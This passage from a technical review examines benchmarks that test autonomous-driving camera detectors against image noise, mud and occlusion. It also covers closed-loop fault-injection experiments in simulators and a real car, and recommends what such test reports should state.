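*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard template for these tests. It tests classifiers on 15 corruptions at five levels each, including Gaussian, shot and impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise. The Gaussian noise has σ = 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 on the 0–1 scale, or about 20, 31, 46, 66 and 97 brightness steps. Even the weakest level exceeds the strongest noise in the banana pictures described earlier, which was about 14 steps.

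None of the 15 corruptions is a solid occlusion. The closest is frost, which blends photographs of ice into the picture. Four extra corruptions, meant for developing methods rather than scoring them, include "spatter", which draws water drops at the lower severity levels and brown mud at the top two.

Michaelis and colleagues applied the same 15 corruptions to three collections of images for object detection, including the street scenes of Cityscapes. Standard detectors of the time kept only about 30–60% of their performance on clean images. However, the same noise level σ can be harder in one collection than in another. If an image is twice as many pixels wide and high, the same object covers four times as many pixels, and its signal-to-noise ratio doubles by the earlier formula.

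For 3D detection, which places boxes in space around the car, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) built a larger test in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*. Its 27 corruptions cover weather, sensor noise and misaligned sensors, but not a dirty lens. Possenti and colleagues note that the test also includes simultaneous noise in the camera and lidar. Dong and colleagues found camera-only detectors extremely vulnerable to corrupted images.

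*RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023) tests networks that combine several camera views into a map seen from above. It applies eight kinds of corruption, including fog, darkness and motion blur. Another switches off some of the car's cameras entirely, the most extreme form of solid occlusion, but none covers only part of a view. Networks that scored higher on clean images generally also did better on corrupted ones, much as Mahin and colleagues later found for weather.

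In 2023, Yu, Tao and colleagues tested the effect of mud in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*. They sprayed mud on a transparent film, held it over a camera lens and photographed a white background. They then used software to cut out the mud as a mask, which they pasted onto images from nuScenes and Waymo. They moved and rotated the film and varied the size of the spots to produce many masks. Because the mud was in front of a real lens, the masks should include the soft edges that a drawn rectangle lacks.

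| Benchmark | What it tests | Random pixel noise | Opaque obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Classifiers | Three kinds | Only in the spare set |
| Michaelis and colleagues | Detectors with flat boxes | The same three kinds | None |
| Dong and colleagues | 3D detectors | In camera and lidar | None on the camera |
| RoboBEV | 3D perception from cameras | Not as a separate test | Whole cameras switched off |
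| Yu and colleagues | 3D detectors | None | Photographed mud |

None of these five benchmarks includes both random pixel noise and an opaque patch over part of the lens, so a network can have a good published robustness score even if no one has tested it on one of the two faults.

Yu and colleagues corrupted every frame, tested one fault at a time, and kept the original labels. The table gives the mAP on nuScenes in per cent.

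| Network | Sensors | Clean | Mud on the lenses | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | Cameras | 34.9 | 14.3 | 41% |
| PointAugmenting | Cameras and lidar | 46.9 | 40.7 | 87% |
| MVX-Net | Cameras and lidar | 61.0 | 45.5 | 75% |
| TransFusion | Cameras and lidar | 66.9 | 65.5 | 98% |
| BEVFusion | Cameras and lidar | 67.9 | 65.3 | 96% |

Mud lowered DETR3D's score about as much as missing cameras did. The score averaged 14.5 over two tests, one with a single camera removed and one with only the front camera left. Lidar helps a lot, but only if the network can work without the camera. With muddy lenses, MVX-Net scored well below CenterPoint, a lidar-only network with an mAP of 56.8. The two networks have different designs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that MVX-Net would have scored higher without camera input.

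DETR3D's score averaged 17.6 across four camera faults, or 50% of its clean score. Among those faults, it kept 41% of the clean score under mud and 69% when the camera's recorded position was slightly wrong. On Waymo images, the same network design kept 67% under mud. The share kept therefore depends on the dataset and the training as well as the fault, so it's not safe to assume that a figure from one car applies to another.

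### Six detectors and 130 faults

Ceccarelli and Secci tested a much wider range of camera faults on six detectors, using images from KITTI. FastBox, SqueezeDet, SqueezeDet+ and ResNet50 (a SqueezeDet variant built on the network of that name) use a single camera. The researchers retrained these four and tested them on 480 images not used in training. The other two, DSGN and Disp R-CNN, use a pair of cameras. The researchers tested these with their published weights on 500 images, and put the fault in only one of the two cameras.

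The 130 settings included 36 pictures of dirt, 25 levels of blur, 16 scratched or broken lenses, 10 levels of brightness, 10 levels of noise and 5 pictures of raindrops. Applying each setting to every test image produced 62,400 altered images for a single-camera detector. The score was the AP for cars. The table gives the average score in per cent over all overlays of each type, with the score for the worst single overlay in brackets.

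| Detector | Clean | Scratches | Dirt | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastBox | 87 | 83 (68) | 86 (78) | 71 (38) |
| SqueezeDet | 86 | 83 (69) | 84 (74) | 67 (33) |
| SqueezeDet+ | 89 | 87 (72) | 88 (78) | 74 (41) |
| ResNet50 | 88 | 82 (60) | 86 (78) | 67 (21) |
| DSGN, two cameras | 90 | 89 (87) | 90 (88) | 87 (81) |
| Disp R-CNN, two cameras | 90 | 89 (81) | 90 (89) | 84 (71) |

Most dirt and scratch overlays lowered the score only slightly, and a few even raised it. FastBox's score, for example, rose from 86.6 on clean images to 87.3 with one of the dirt overlays. Ceccarelli and Secci treat such gains as small fluctuations, so a loss of half a point is not evidence of harm either.

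Rain was far worse. ResNet50 averaged 67 over five rain overlays, but the average is a poor summary because the results were so uneven. The detector scored 21 on the worst overlay, losing three quarters of its score, so it must have averaged about 78 on the other four, a loss of about a tenth.

The more overlays there are, the less a single bad one affects the average. If one of the 36 dirt pictures had reduced ResNet50's score to 0 and the rest had left it at 88, the average would have been 88 × 35 / 36 ≈ 86, which matches its actual average. Only the reported minimum of 78 rules this out.

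The two-camera detectors appear much more robust, but they still had one clean view. Their scores for 2D boxes also understate the loss in depth accuracy. Under the worst rain, Disp R-CNN's AP fell from 90 to 71 for 2D boxes and from 58 to 27 for 3D boxes. The 3D loss is more serious because a car needs an object's distance as well as its outline.

Several faults that look harmless lowered detection scores more than dirt did. No detector scored above 60 on images blurred by averaging blocks of 10 × 10 pixels, although people could still make out the cars. Strong colour fringes combined with blur lowered FastBox's score from 87 to below 1. By contrast, 500 scattered dead pixels lowered scores by at most about four points.

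We can learn little about mud from the good results with dirt, because many of the overlays were probably translucent. *Python Image Failures*, the code that Secci and Ceccarelli published, pastes an overlay using the overlay's own transparency. For overlays without transparency, the suggested settings mix 35% of the overlay with 65% of the scene and then brighten the result, for instance by a factor of 1.6. With these values, the scene ends up with 0.65 × 1.6 = 1.04 times its original contrast. The dirt then adds a pattern on top of the scene but blocks none of it, except in areas that become too bright to record, so the M defined earlier is far from 1.

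### A noise level without a scale

In the same experiment, AP fell steadily as noise increased from σ = 0.2 to σ = 5. Ceccarelli and Secci plot this decline and call the lowest level "very low noise" and the highest "excessive disturbance". They do not say which brightness scale σ refers to, and neither of the usual scales fits both descriptions. Noise of σ = 5 is barely visible on the 0–255 scale, while σ = 0.2 on the 0–1 scale equals 51 of those 255 steps, which is stronger than the middle noise level in ImageNet-C.

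The published code suggests an explanation. Its noise script draws a random number n for each of a pixel's three colour values, drops everything after the decimal point, and stores the result as an 8-bit number, which can only hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. If g is that stored number and x the original colour value, the new value is

x′ = (x + x · g) mod 256.

The script multiplies the picture by the noise instead of adding the noise to it, and results above 255 wrap round to the dark end of the scale. It cuts each noise value n to a whole number g, then changes a pixel value x to x(1 + g). When n is 1.4, g is 1, so a pixel value of 100 doubles to 200, but 150 becomes 300 − 256 = 44. When n is −1.4, the script should store g as −1, which an ordinary PC turns into 255. The new pixel value is then 256x, which wraps round to 0.

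Whenever n lies between −1 and 1, the colour value doesn't change at all. The next table shows how often that happens.

| σ | Colour values left unchanged | Effect on a KITTI image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.9999% | About one altered value in the whole image |
| 1 | 68% | 14% of values become 0, and 14% double or wrap round |
| 5 | 16% | Little of the original picture remains |

This fits the descriptions "very low" and "excessive" much better than additive noise on either scale. It also means the test's noise was closer to impulse noise than to Gaussian noise, since at σ = 1 most values stay unchanged while the rest jump.

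The pixel values probably wrapped round, but this is uncertain because the script can't run as published. It loads the image under one variable name and then uses another that it never defines, so the researchers must have used a different version. The paper describes the corruption as adding Gaussian noise to the image. The experiment is good evidence that these six detectors got worse as this kind of noise increased, but its noise levels can't be matched to those of ImageNet-C or a real camera.

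### Does noise do more harm than occlusion?

*Performance Evaluation of Visual Object Detection Models of Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Lu, 2025) directly compares solid occlusion and sensor noise. Lu fine-tuned YOLO11x, the largest version of the YOLO11 detector, on KITTI and tested it on the original images and seven altered copies. The strength of the alteration was chosen at random for each image, within a set range.

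| Images | Precision | Recall | Recall for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.763 | 0.400 | 0.124 |
| Brighter or darker | 0.761 | 0.383 | 0.109 |
| Rectangles over 5–30% of the image | 0.671 | 0.358 | 0.102 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.745 | 0.273 | 0.080 |
| Fog | 0.784 | 0.174 | 0.027 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise on 2–7% of pixels | 0.704 | 0.166 | 0.031 |
| Motion blur | 0.701 | 0.112 | 0.009 |
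| Gaussian noise, σ = 5–20 | 0.713 | 0.035 | 0.007 |

Gaussian noise reduced the detector's recall by 91%, while the rectangles reduced it by only 10%. Noise barely changed precision, as in the weather tests described earlier. The average score of the remaining boxes fell only from 0.77 to 0.71, so the detector performed much worse than its output suggested.

The figure for noise may overstate how many objects the network failed to detect, because Lu required an IoU of 0.8 and so counted a box that noise had merely shifted as a miss. Lu also attributes the low recall on the original pictures to this strict threshold, together with harder images. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the same network had an mAP of 0.988 on its validation images.

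The noise was also mild. On the 0–255 scale, which the numbers imply, σ = 20 is about the weakest level in ImageNet-C, so a collapse of 91% at or below that level is surprising. Lu does not state how the program handled values outside the range. A common programming mistake could cause such a collapse. If the program stores a noise value of −5 as an 8-bit number, it becomes 251, and adding that to almost any colour value with a cut-off at 255 gives the maximum. Nearly half of all colour values would then be at the maximum. There is no evidence that this happened, but somebody should repeat the test before anyone relies on the 91% figure.

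Even with perfect arithmetic, the ranking would depend on the chosen severities, as the made-up detector from earlier shows. In the first test, noise looked worse than the patch, with a mean AP of 0.40 against 0.50. If the testers then chose weaker noise, with σ = 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, they might get APs of 0.58, 0.54 and 0.42. With larger patches, covering 20%, 40% and 60% of the image, they might get 0.50, 0.39 and 0.25. The mean AP would then be 0.51 for noise and 0.38 for the patch, reversing the ranking even though the detector is the same and its mPC is still 0.45.

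Noise is measured in brightness steps and occlusion in the percentage of the image covered, so their severities cannot be compared directly. A fair comparison would need to match the two faults by how often they occur on the road, and such data are scarce. Testers could instead plot the detector's recall against the severity of each fault and find the level at which recall falls by, say, a tenth. This would give a limit for each fault without ranking them.

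Noise affects every object in the image, but a patch affects only the objects it touches. If the rectangles cover 17.5% of the image on average, the middle of Lu's range, and can land anywhere, including the sky, losing about 10% of the objects is unsurprising. But the detector has no chance of seeing an object completely behind a rectangle, so occlusion can be mild for the average object and still hide a pedestrian the car needs to avoid.

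Patch position also explains part of the disagreement between studies. When Choudhry and Das covered a similar share of the image, YOLOv8l lost 41% of the objects it had found before. Many of their patches were placed where they were more likely to cover traffic. Their counting rules also differed from Lu's, so position may not account for the whole gap.

### Newer detectors and tools

*Investigating the Impact of Environmental Factors on Autonomous Vehicle Sensors* (2025) compares five generations of YOLO, from YOLOv8 to YOLOv12, on 558 street images from Győr, Hungary. The researchers used an image-editing library to add simulated mud, water drops and sun flare. YOLOv10 had the best precision overall, but YOLOv12 found slightly more objects in several of the heavier mud and glare tests.

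The five "intensity levels" for mud in that study may not measure how thick the mud was. The researchers set the levels with the library's probability setting, using 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. This setting normally controls how likely the program is to alter an image at all. If it worked that way here, level 1 put mud on about a fifth of the images and level 5 put mud of the same thickness on all of them. A steady decline over the five levels would then reflect only the growing share of muddy images.

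Tools from 2026 are designed to make such settings explicit. The toolkit of Possenti and colleagues has 94 fault routines, of which 41 are for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Each routine has four severity levels, and a label for every frame records the type of fault, its severity and the affected part of the sensor. The toolkit can also apply a fault to consecutive frames, called a burst, and repeat the same burst exactly. This lets testers check for the long gaps that matter most on the road and that single images can't reveal. Possenti and colleagues have so far published example pictures but no detector scores.

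Two smaller efforts have similar aims. *Data Toolkits*, the guide to Yu and colleagues' software, describes a file that stores the fault settings for each camera image and lidar scan, so others can rebuild the same test set. *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera-Radar Datasets* (Morales and Habibi, 2025) extends the approach to cars that combine cameras with radar.

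VisionFault-350K is a much larger collection, with 350,751 faulty images. Pasandideh, Azarafza and Rettberg (2026), in *Hardware-Aware Characterization of Edge AI Inference under LLM-Driven Fault Injection*, made them from 1,489 pictures from a small robot that followed a black line across a warehouse floor. They used a language model to write 7,950 descriptions of faults, such as ice, night or a failing camera, and the image generator Stable Diffusion to redraw the pictures to match.

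The researchers ran three small YOLO detectors on these images and measured what share of the original detections remained. The averages were about 89% for YOLOv10s and 92% for both YOLOv11s and YOLO2026n, and no group of images fell below 70%. They were mainly interested in the robot's computer, whose power use, memory and temperature stayed within safe limits. They conclude that YOLO2026n is the strongest candidate for safety-critical use.

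The detection results don't support so broad a conclusion. The robot's camera looked down at 45 degrees in a building, at speeds below 1 m/s, so the tests did not cover distant pedestrians or oncoming cars. An image generator also has no σ or patch size. A setting controls how strongly it changes the picture, but the same setting may blur one object and redraw another. If an object is no longer detected, the detector may have missed it or the generator may have painted over it. A retention of 92% is therefore hard to compare with an rPC, and it doesn't separate the effects of noise from those of occlusion.

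### Are synthetic faults realistic enough?

A common objection to all these tests is that real faults look different. Yu and colleagues themselves raise it against an earlier test that added noise to camera pixels and lidar reflections, writing that such cases "almost never appear in real scenes". The objection is fair for strong, even noise in broad daylight, but noise in general is common because every camera produces it at night.

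Researchers have compared synthetic and real conditions most thoroughly for classifiers. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models and found that robustness to synthetic corruptions often carried over little or not at all to natural changes. But many of those natural changes, such as a new set of photographs of the same kinds of object, had nothing to do with the camera. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, studied a closer match and found that training methods that helped with synthetic blur also helped with real blurry photographs. Synthetic tests seem to be a good guide only when the real fault alters the image in much the same way.

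By that standard, the usual noise test poorly imitates a camera at night, for the reasons given earlier. Lu compared the KITTI results with a Chinese industry report on road tests, in which detectors also missed more pedestrians at night and in dense fog. But driving at night combines noise with darkness, blur and perhaps a dirty lens, so the two sets of results agree only in the direction of the effect.

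The comparison by Choudhry and Das suggests that drawn dirt shapes may exaggerate the damage. *Investigating the Impact of Environmental Factors on Autonomous Vehicle Sensors* raises the opposite risk, that real dirt may form more complex patterns than simulated dirt. The photographed masks of Yu and colleagues partly avoid both problems, but they can't reproduce the glow of dirt in low sun because their mud comes from pictures of a white background.

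Realism matters least when the test image simulates a patch that blocks all the light, which is the most dangerous case. A black rectangle on the image removes the same information as mud or tape on the lens, so it is a sound test of whether a car can cope with losing part of its view.

Engineers can use a corrupted test set to find a detector's weaknesses, compare two versions of it and check whether an update made it worse. The results can't predict how many pedestrians a car will miss per year, because the set doesn't contain faults in proportion to how often they occur on the road.

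### What a test report should state

Most of the doubts above would disappear if the reports gave a few more details. For noise, the report should give σ and its scale, and say whether the program adds the noise before or after resizing the image. It should also say what happens to values outside the range, because clipping at 0 and 255 is standard, but wrapping round produces a different corruption. Publishing a few altered images lets readers check this.

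A report on an occlusion test should give the patch's size, preferably in degrees of the camera's view, along with its opacity, colour, edge softness and position. The share of the image covered is not enough, because covering 5% of the sky is a different test from covering 5% of the road ahead. If the program picks the position at random, the report should also give the rule and the random seed so that others can repeat the test. Several seeds are better than one, since a single random patch may hit a pedestrian or miss everyone by chance.

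The results should include recall at the confidence threshold the car uses, because AP can stay the same while confidence scores fall below that threshold. They should also separate objects by size and distance. In the blemish tests, detection of the largest quarter of objects barely declined, so the overall figure represented neither near nor far objects. Recall for pedestrians about 20 to 40 m away is especially informative at 50 km/h, because the car's stopping distance at that speed is about 27 m.

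Finally, the report should give the worst case alongside the mean, with the number of settings tested. The worst of 36 overlays will usually be lower than the worst of 5, even if the two sets are equally harsh, because there are more chances to find a bad one. The report should also show the worst image. ResNet50's score of 21% in the worst rain is concerning, but an engineer needs to see the raindrops to know whether the car's camera could ever produce such an image.

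## Injecting faults while the car drives

A corrupted test set can show how many objects a detector misses, but not whether the car would have hit anything. Its images were recorded on earlier drives, so missing a pedestrian in one frame has no effect on the next. In a closed-loop test, the software drives the car, and the car's new position determines what the camera records next. Most of these tests run in a simulator, but in 2026 researchers in Munich published one with a real car on a public street.

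### Between the camera and the driving software

An injector is a program that sits between the camera and the driving software. It alters each frame and passes it on in the usual format, so testers don't have to change the driving software. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2025) describes an injector of this kind for three driving simulators. The injector logs the frames, the driving commands, the fault settings and the random seed, so testers can replay a drive that ended badly.

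The same method can work on a real car. Many research cars run on ROS, a system in which programs publish data under a name and other programs subscribe to that name. The injector subscribes to the raw camera images and publishes altered copies with the original timestamps. The driving software then reads the copies.

At 30 frames a second, the injector has 33 milliseconds to process each frame. If it takes longer, the driving software receives the images late. Delay is itself a fault, and Jha and colleagues injected it on purpose with AVFI, the 2018 tool that the labels "Gaussian" and "SolidOcc" come from. When they delayed the driving commands by up to 30 frames, or two seconds in their simulator, traffic violations rose significantly. A slow injector could therefore cause crashes that testers blame on the noise or the mud.

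### Errors that build up, fade or do not matter

In recorded images, the car is always where the original driver put it. If the software steers slightly too far left on every frame, an offline test records a small error each time. On the road, the same errors would move the car further left until something corrected them.

A simple model shows why the direction of the errors matters as well as their size. Let y be the car's distance from the middle of its lane. Every second the car removes a fifth of that distance, and the camera fault adds a new error e:

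y_next = 0.8 · y + e.

If e is always 5 cm to the left, the car settles 5 / 0.2 = 25 cm from the middle. If e is 5 cm to the left or right at random, the errors partly cancel, and the typical distance is only 5 / √(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 8 cm. An offline test gives both faults the same mean squared error, 25 cm². If the fault also hides the lane so well that the car corrects only a fiftieth of its distance from the middle each second, the constant error makes the car drift towards a point 2.5 m from the middle, which is outside most lanes.

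Errors can also fade. If the images become clean again while the first car is 25 cm off, less than 3 cm of that error remains after ten seconds. Other errors never affect the driving. Missing a car parked across the street lowers recall as much as missing a pedestrian in front of the bumper, but the planner would probably have driven past the parked car the same way if the detector had found it.

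In a closed-loop test, a drive with an injected fault soon differs from the clean drive in more than the fault itself. A car that brakes half a second later meets different traffic at the next junction. Testers can no longer match each object across clean and faulty images, so they need many drives to separate the fault's effect from chance.

### AVFI and its measures

AVFI works in CARLA, an open-source simulator with streets, traffic and pedestrians. CARLA outputs the picture from a camera on the car's hood, along with the car's speed and position. AVFI alters the picture and passes it to the driving network, which sends its commands back to the simulator. AVFI can also flip bits in the hardware, delay or drop messages, and add noise to the network's weights.

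Jha and colleagues measure the result in four ways. The mission success rate is the share of trips that the car completes within a time limit. Violations per kilometre count lane violations, driving on the kerb and collisions, while accidents per kilometre count only collisions. The time to a traffic violation is the time between injecting a fault and the violation it causes. A longer time is better because the system has more chance to detect the fault and recover.

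None of these measures is enough on its own. A car that stops when its camera fails commits no violations but completes no missions. A car that hits a pedestrian after 100 m and then stops has 10 violations per kilometre, the same rate as a car that strays over a lane line ten times in a kilometre.

Newer tests often combine the measures. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, add mud-like patches and local noise to the camera images in CARLA and report the driving score, CARLA's usual measure. This score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for infractions, so a car that completes 80% of its route with a penalty factor of 0.5 scores 40.

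Jha and colleagues describe AVFI's results as preliminary. Their two-page paper plots success and violations for each camera fault, but the text gives neither the values nor the number of runs. It reports only that both measures varied more from trip to trip when the camera was faulty. This is evidence that such faults can cause traffic violations, but it doesn't show whether solid occlusion or Gaussian noise is worse. The paper's main contribution was the method, which later tools developed further. Possenti and colleagues list CarFASE, which injects brightness and salt-and-pepper faults in CARLA, along with DriveFI and FADE, which search for the most harmful faults.

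### Mud on OpenPilot's camera

OpenPilot is open-source driver-assistance software from Comma.ai that people have used in real cars. In 2018 it relied mainly on radar to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead and used a camera to stay in its lane. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* reports how faults affected OpenPilot in a simulated car travelling at 60 miles per hour (97 km/h) behind a slower vehicle.

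To imitate mud or snow on the camera, the researchers drew dark round blobs with a radius of 5 to 50 pixels in random places and blurred their edges. They started the fault only when the car was in a situation that their safety analysis had marked as dangerous, such as closing in on the vehicle ahead with too short a gap. This situation never arose in 60 of 200 runs. In the other 140, the blobs led to a hazard 72 times, or 51%. When the researchers started the fault at random times instead, it led to a hazard in 74 of 200 runs, or 37%. Testing at random times may therefore understate how dangerous mud is in the situations that matter.

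Simulated rain caused hazards in 93% of the runs in which it started, and snowfall in 41%. Fog, blur and extra brightness caused none. When a camera fault caused a hazard, the car typically left its lane. In some runs it then hit the vehicle ahead while trying to get back, an error that tests on separate images could not have revealed.

Over all faults, including those in the radar and the car's own sensors, 402 of 1,316 hazards (31%) occurred without any alert to the driver. The study doesn't give this share for the mud alone. The only alerts that appeared were for steering at its limit, an imminent collision, missing radar messages and missing camera messages. A muddy camera still sends its messages on time, so it could trigger an alert only indirectly, once the car was already steering hard or closing in on something.

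These results apply only loosely to the real OpenPilot, whose vision software was not public. The researchers replaced that software with a small network that detected lane markings in recorded videos. They shifted the video sideways when the simulated car drifted, so the simulation was only partly closed-loop. The network also did not detect vehicles or pedestrians.

In 557 of the study's runs, the researchers falsified the camera's estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead. None of these runs led to a hazard, because the cruise control relied on the radar. When the radar was wrong, the correct camera estimate did not prevent the hazards.

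### 2,700 simulated drives

Ceccarelli and Secci also tested their camera faults in the CARLA simulator. They ran 150 trips with clean images and 150 with each of 17 faults, totaling 2,700 trips and about 80 hours of simulated driving. One third of the trips followed a straight road, one third included a single turn, and the rest were longer routes with several turns. Every trip had 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians, with the same starting positions in each repetition. A trip ended when the car reached its destination, hit something or ran out of time.

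The driving software received a 384 × 160 pixel image and the car's speed. It marked five points in the image for the car to drive through, and a controller turned these into steering, throttle and braking commands. Its training had included images with blur, missing pixels and Gaussian noise.

With clean images the car had 4 collisions in 150 trips, all on the longer routes. A single dead pixel led to 5 collisions and faint banding to 6, neither of which is a real difference from clean images. The worst results came from a completely black image, strong blur, noise with σ = 1, condensation and a broken lens. If the noise script worked as reconstructed earlier, the noise was not truly Gaussian, so training may have prepared the car poorly for it. The one dirt overlay tested was not among the worst faults, but it may have been translucent, like many of the overlays in the detector tests.

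The black image is a solid occlusion of the camera's entire view, yet some cars finished their trips with it. On a straight road, a car receiving only black images keeps going, and if nothing is in its way, it reaches the destination and the trip counts as a success. A high success rate on an easy route is therefore weak evidence that the software can cope with a fault.

Most collisions happened while the car was turning, whereas the software generally avoided a vehicle directly in front. Ceccarelli and Secci explain that the damaged images were too poor for planning a path through a turn but good enough to show an obstacle right ahead. This fits the earlier signal-to-noise calculation, since a vehicle just in front of the camera covers a large part of the image. This result is less reassuring for pedestrians, who are smaller and often step out from the side.

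The order of the faults also differed depending on whether they were ranked by success or by collisions. In a few trips, the car stopped for a vehicle on a collision course and never started moving again, so it ran out of time without hitting anything. Counting only collisions would make such a trip look safe, although a car standing still in traffic is also a hazard.

Even with 2,700 trips, chance could affect the results, because each fault was tested on only 50 trips per type of route. If a fault causes no collisions in 50 independent trips, its true collision rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence.

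### A real car at 20 km/h

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested 72 faults, 41 for cameras and 31 for lidar. They applied the faults first to recorded data, then on the car's own computer, and finally in a moving Volkswagen Passat.

The camera faults came from PerturbationDrive and had five severity levels, which Leonhard and colleagues set by eye. They strengthened each fault until a person could no longer reliably make out the scene, put level 5 just below that point and divided the range into equal steps. This is a reasonable way to match the severity of noise and patches, since the two have no common unit, although the limit for a network may differ from a person's.

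The camera system was a steering network modelled on DAVE-2, an early design that turns a picture directly into a steering angle. It had learned from 292,000 images taken on 150 drives along the street where the tests later took place.

For the offline test, the researchers recorded a 128-second drive, altered its 3,840 images and compared the network's steering on the altered and original images. The mean squared error, averaged over the five severity levels, was 0.10 for Gaussian noise and 1.62 for cutout, which blacks out parts of the image and comes closest to solid occlusion. The researchers describe a deviation of 3.14 as half a turn of the steering wheel, so the unit must be radians. The square root of the error gives a typical deviation of 18 degrees at the wheel for noise and 73 degrees for cutout.

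The test on the car's computer measured whether each fault could be applied within the limit of 33 milliseconds. Cutout took 0.2 milliseconds on average and Gaussian noise took 16. Poisson noise took 48, so the road test did not include it, even though it comes closest to photon shot noise, the noise that light produces.

The road test took place on a public street with no lane markings, where parked cars partly blocked the lane. The route had two turns, and the car drove at 20 km/h. The researchers started each fault at level 5 and lowered it one level after every failure until the car completed the route. The table shows eight of the camera faults.

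| Camera fault | Offline error | Largest deviation at the steering wheel | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 1.62 | 325° | Failed at levels 5, 4 and 3, passed at 2 |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | 217° | Passed at level 5 |
| Splatter | 0.59 | 227° | Failed at levels 5 and 4, passed at 3 |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | 167° | Failed at levels 5, 4 and 3, passed at 2 |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | 141° | Failed at levels 5, 4 and 3, passed at 2 |
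| Gaussian noise | 0.10 | 131° | Passed at level 5 |
| Pixelation | 0.10 | 168° | Failed at level 5, passed at 4 |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | 76° | Failed at level 5, passed at 4 |

The car completed the route even with Gaussian noise at its worst level, a better result than the offline figures might suggest. The mean squared error at that level was 0.25, or a typical deviation of 29 degrees at the steering wheel, which turns the front wheels of an ordinary car by about 2 degrees. If the error always pointed the same way, the car would be more than 2 m off course after 20 m. The errors must have largely cancelled, or the network must have corrected them as it went, as in the simple model above. The car also passed at level 5 with salt-and-pepper noise and with speckle noise, which is stronger in bright areas.

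With cutout at levels 4 and 5, the steering swung so violently at the start that the run could not begin. At level 3, the car steered too little in a turn and drifted outwards. The swings may be partly due to where the program places the black patches. Leonhard and colleagues class cutout as a static fault, which alters each frame separately. If the patches land in a new place in every frame, the steering command jumps with them. Mud stays in one place, so it would cause less jumping but might pull the steering steadily to one side.

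Real mud on the windscreen was no easier for the network, which failed in all three drives after 43 to 60% of a slightly longer route. It handled the mud only after retraining on altered images.

### How well the offline test predicted the road

The offline test was a good guide to how the car drove with cutout and Gaussian noise, but not with the other faults in the table. The high-pass filter, which removes broad differences in brightness and keeps the edges, had the same average error as Gaussian noise and a smaller largest deviation, but the car crashed after 96% of the route. With pixelation, the car steered too sharply and failed after 72%. Raindrops had eight times the offline error of either of those faults, yet the car completed the route even with raindrops at the highest level.

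Lambertenghi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.56 between offline error and failure on the road. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. An offline test is therefore useful for a first selection, but engineers can't rely on it to show that a fault is harmless.

The researchers also compared the five worst settings in each list and found no overlap. This result deserves limited weight because most settings were tested only once. The camera and lidar road tests comprised 119 runs, and the published outcomes cover about as many different settings. A single run has a failure rate of either 0 or 100%, so many camera settings tie for worst, and the choice of five among them is largely arbitrary.

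Single runs also limit what we can conclude from the car's success with Gaussian noise. After one completed drive, the true failure rate could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence. Even if we count the car's successful drives with three kinds of noise at level 5 as repetitions of the same test, the rate could still be as high as 63%. The cutout result is firmer, since the car failed at three levels in a row. But all these results come from one car and one network, on a street that was in the network's training data.

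### From steering to detecting objects

None of these driving experiments used a camera-based object detector, and the success with noise applies least to such detectors. A steering network relies on the broad layout of the street, such as the edge of the road. That edge runs through hundreds of pixels, so by the earlier formula it stays visible in noise that would hide a distant pedestrian. The steering network also has no confidence threshold, so noise shifts its steering angle a little, whereas a small drop in a detector's score can remove a pedestrian from the list of detected objects.

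Solid occlusion removes the same information from a steering network as from an object detector, but the two networks need different parts of the image. A patch over the kerb could disrupt the steering without hiding any pedestrians. If the patch covered a pedestrian instead, the steering might not change, and the car would continue towards the person.

The lidar tests of Lambertenghi and colleagues are closer to the detector case, because that system did pass a list of boxes to a planner. It grouped the laser points into clusters and drew a box around each. Here too, the number of missed objects was a poor guide to the outcome. When the researchers removed points at random, the car completed the route even at the worst level, where 65% of the boxes from clean data remained. Impulse noise made the car fail at all three levels, although about 95% of the boxes remained even at the worst one.

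During the drives, vehicles briefly disappeared from the list and came back. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that these short gaps kept the planner from settling on a path, and that some of them were enough to cause a collision. At five scans a second, one missed scan leaves a gap of 0.2 seconds, in which the car travels 1.1 m. The earlier comparison of detectors A and B assumed software that bridges such gaps. Without it, scattered misses can be dangerous too. Camera noise is likely to produce them, because a pedestrian whose score is close to the threshold may clear it in one noisy frame and fall below it in the next.

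Testers can also falsify the detector's output directly, without altering the image. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) describes an injector that changes the measured distance to the vehicle ahead by 10 to 38 m. A partly hidden object can cause the same kind of error, as in the earlier example of the pedestrian with covered legs.

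In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) falsified the whole list of objects. Their simulated car had to cross a junction without traffic lights while five other cars with right of way drove through. About 1.3% of the 8,695 runs without an injected fault ended in a collision. Deleting one of the cars from the list multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, and deleting everything in a blind region 40 to 60 degrees wide multiplied them by 4.9.

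Faults involving the first car to arrive raised the odds sixfold, while those involving the third car lowered them to a quarter of the normal level. Nascimento and colleagues attribute this difference to the timing of the traffic in their scenario. A detector's recall would fall by the same amount in both cases.

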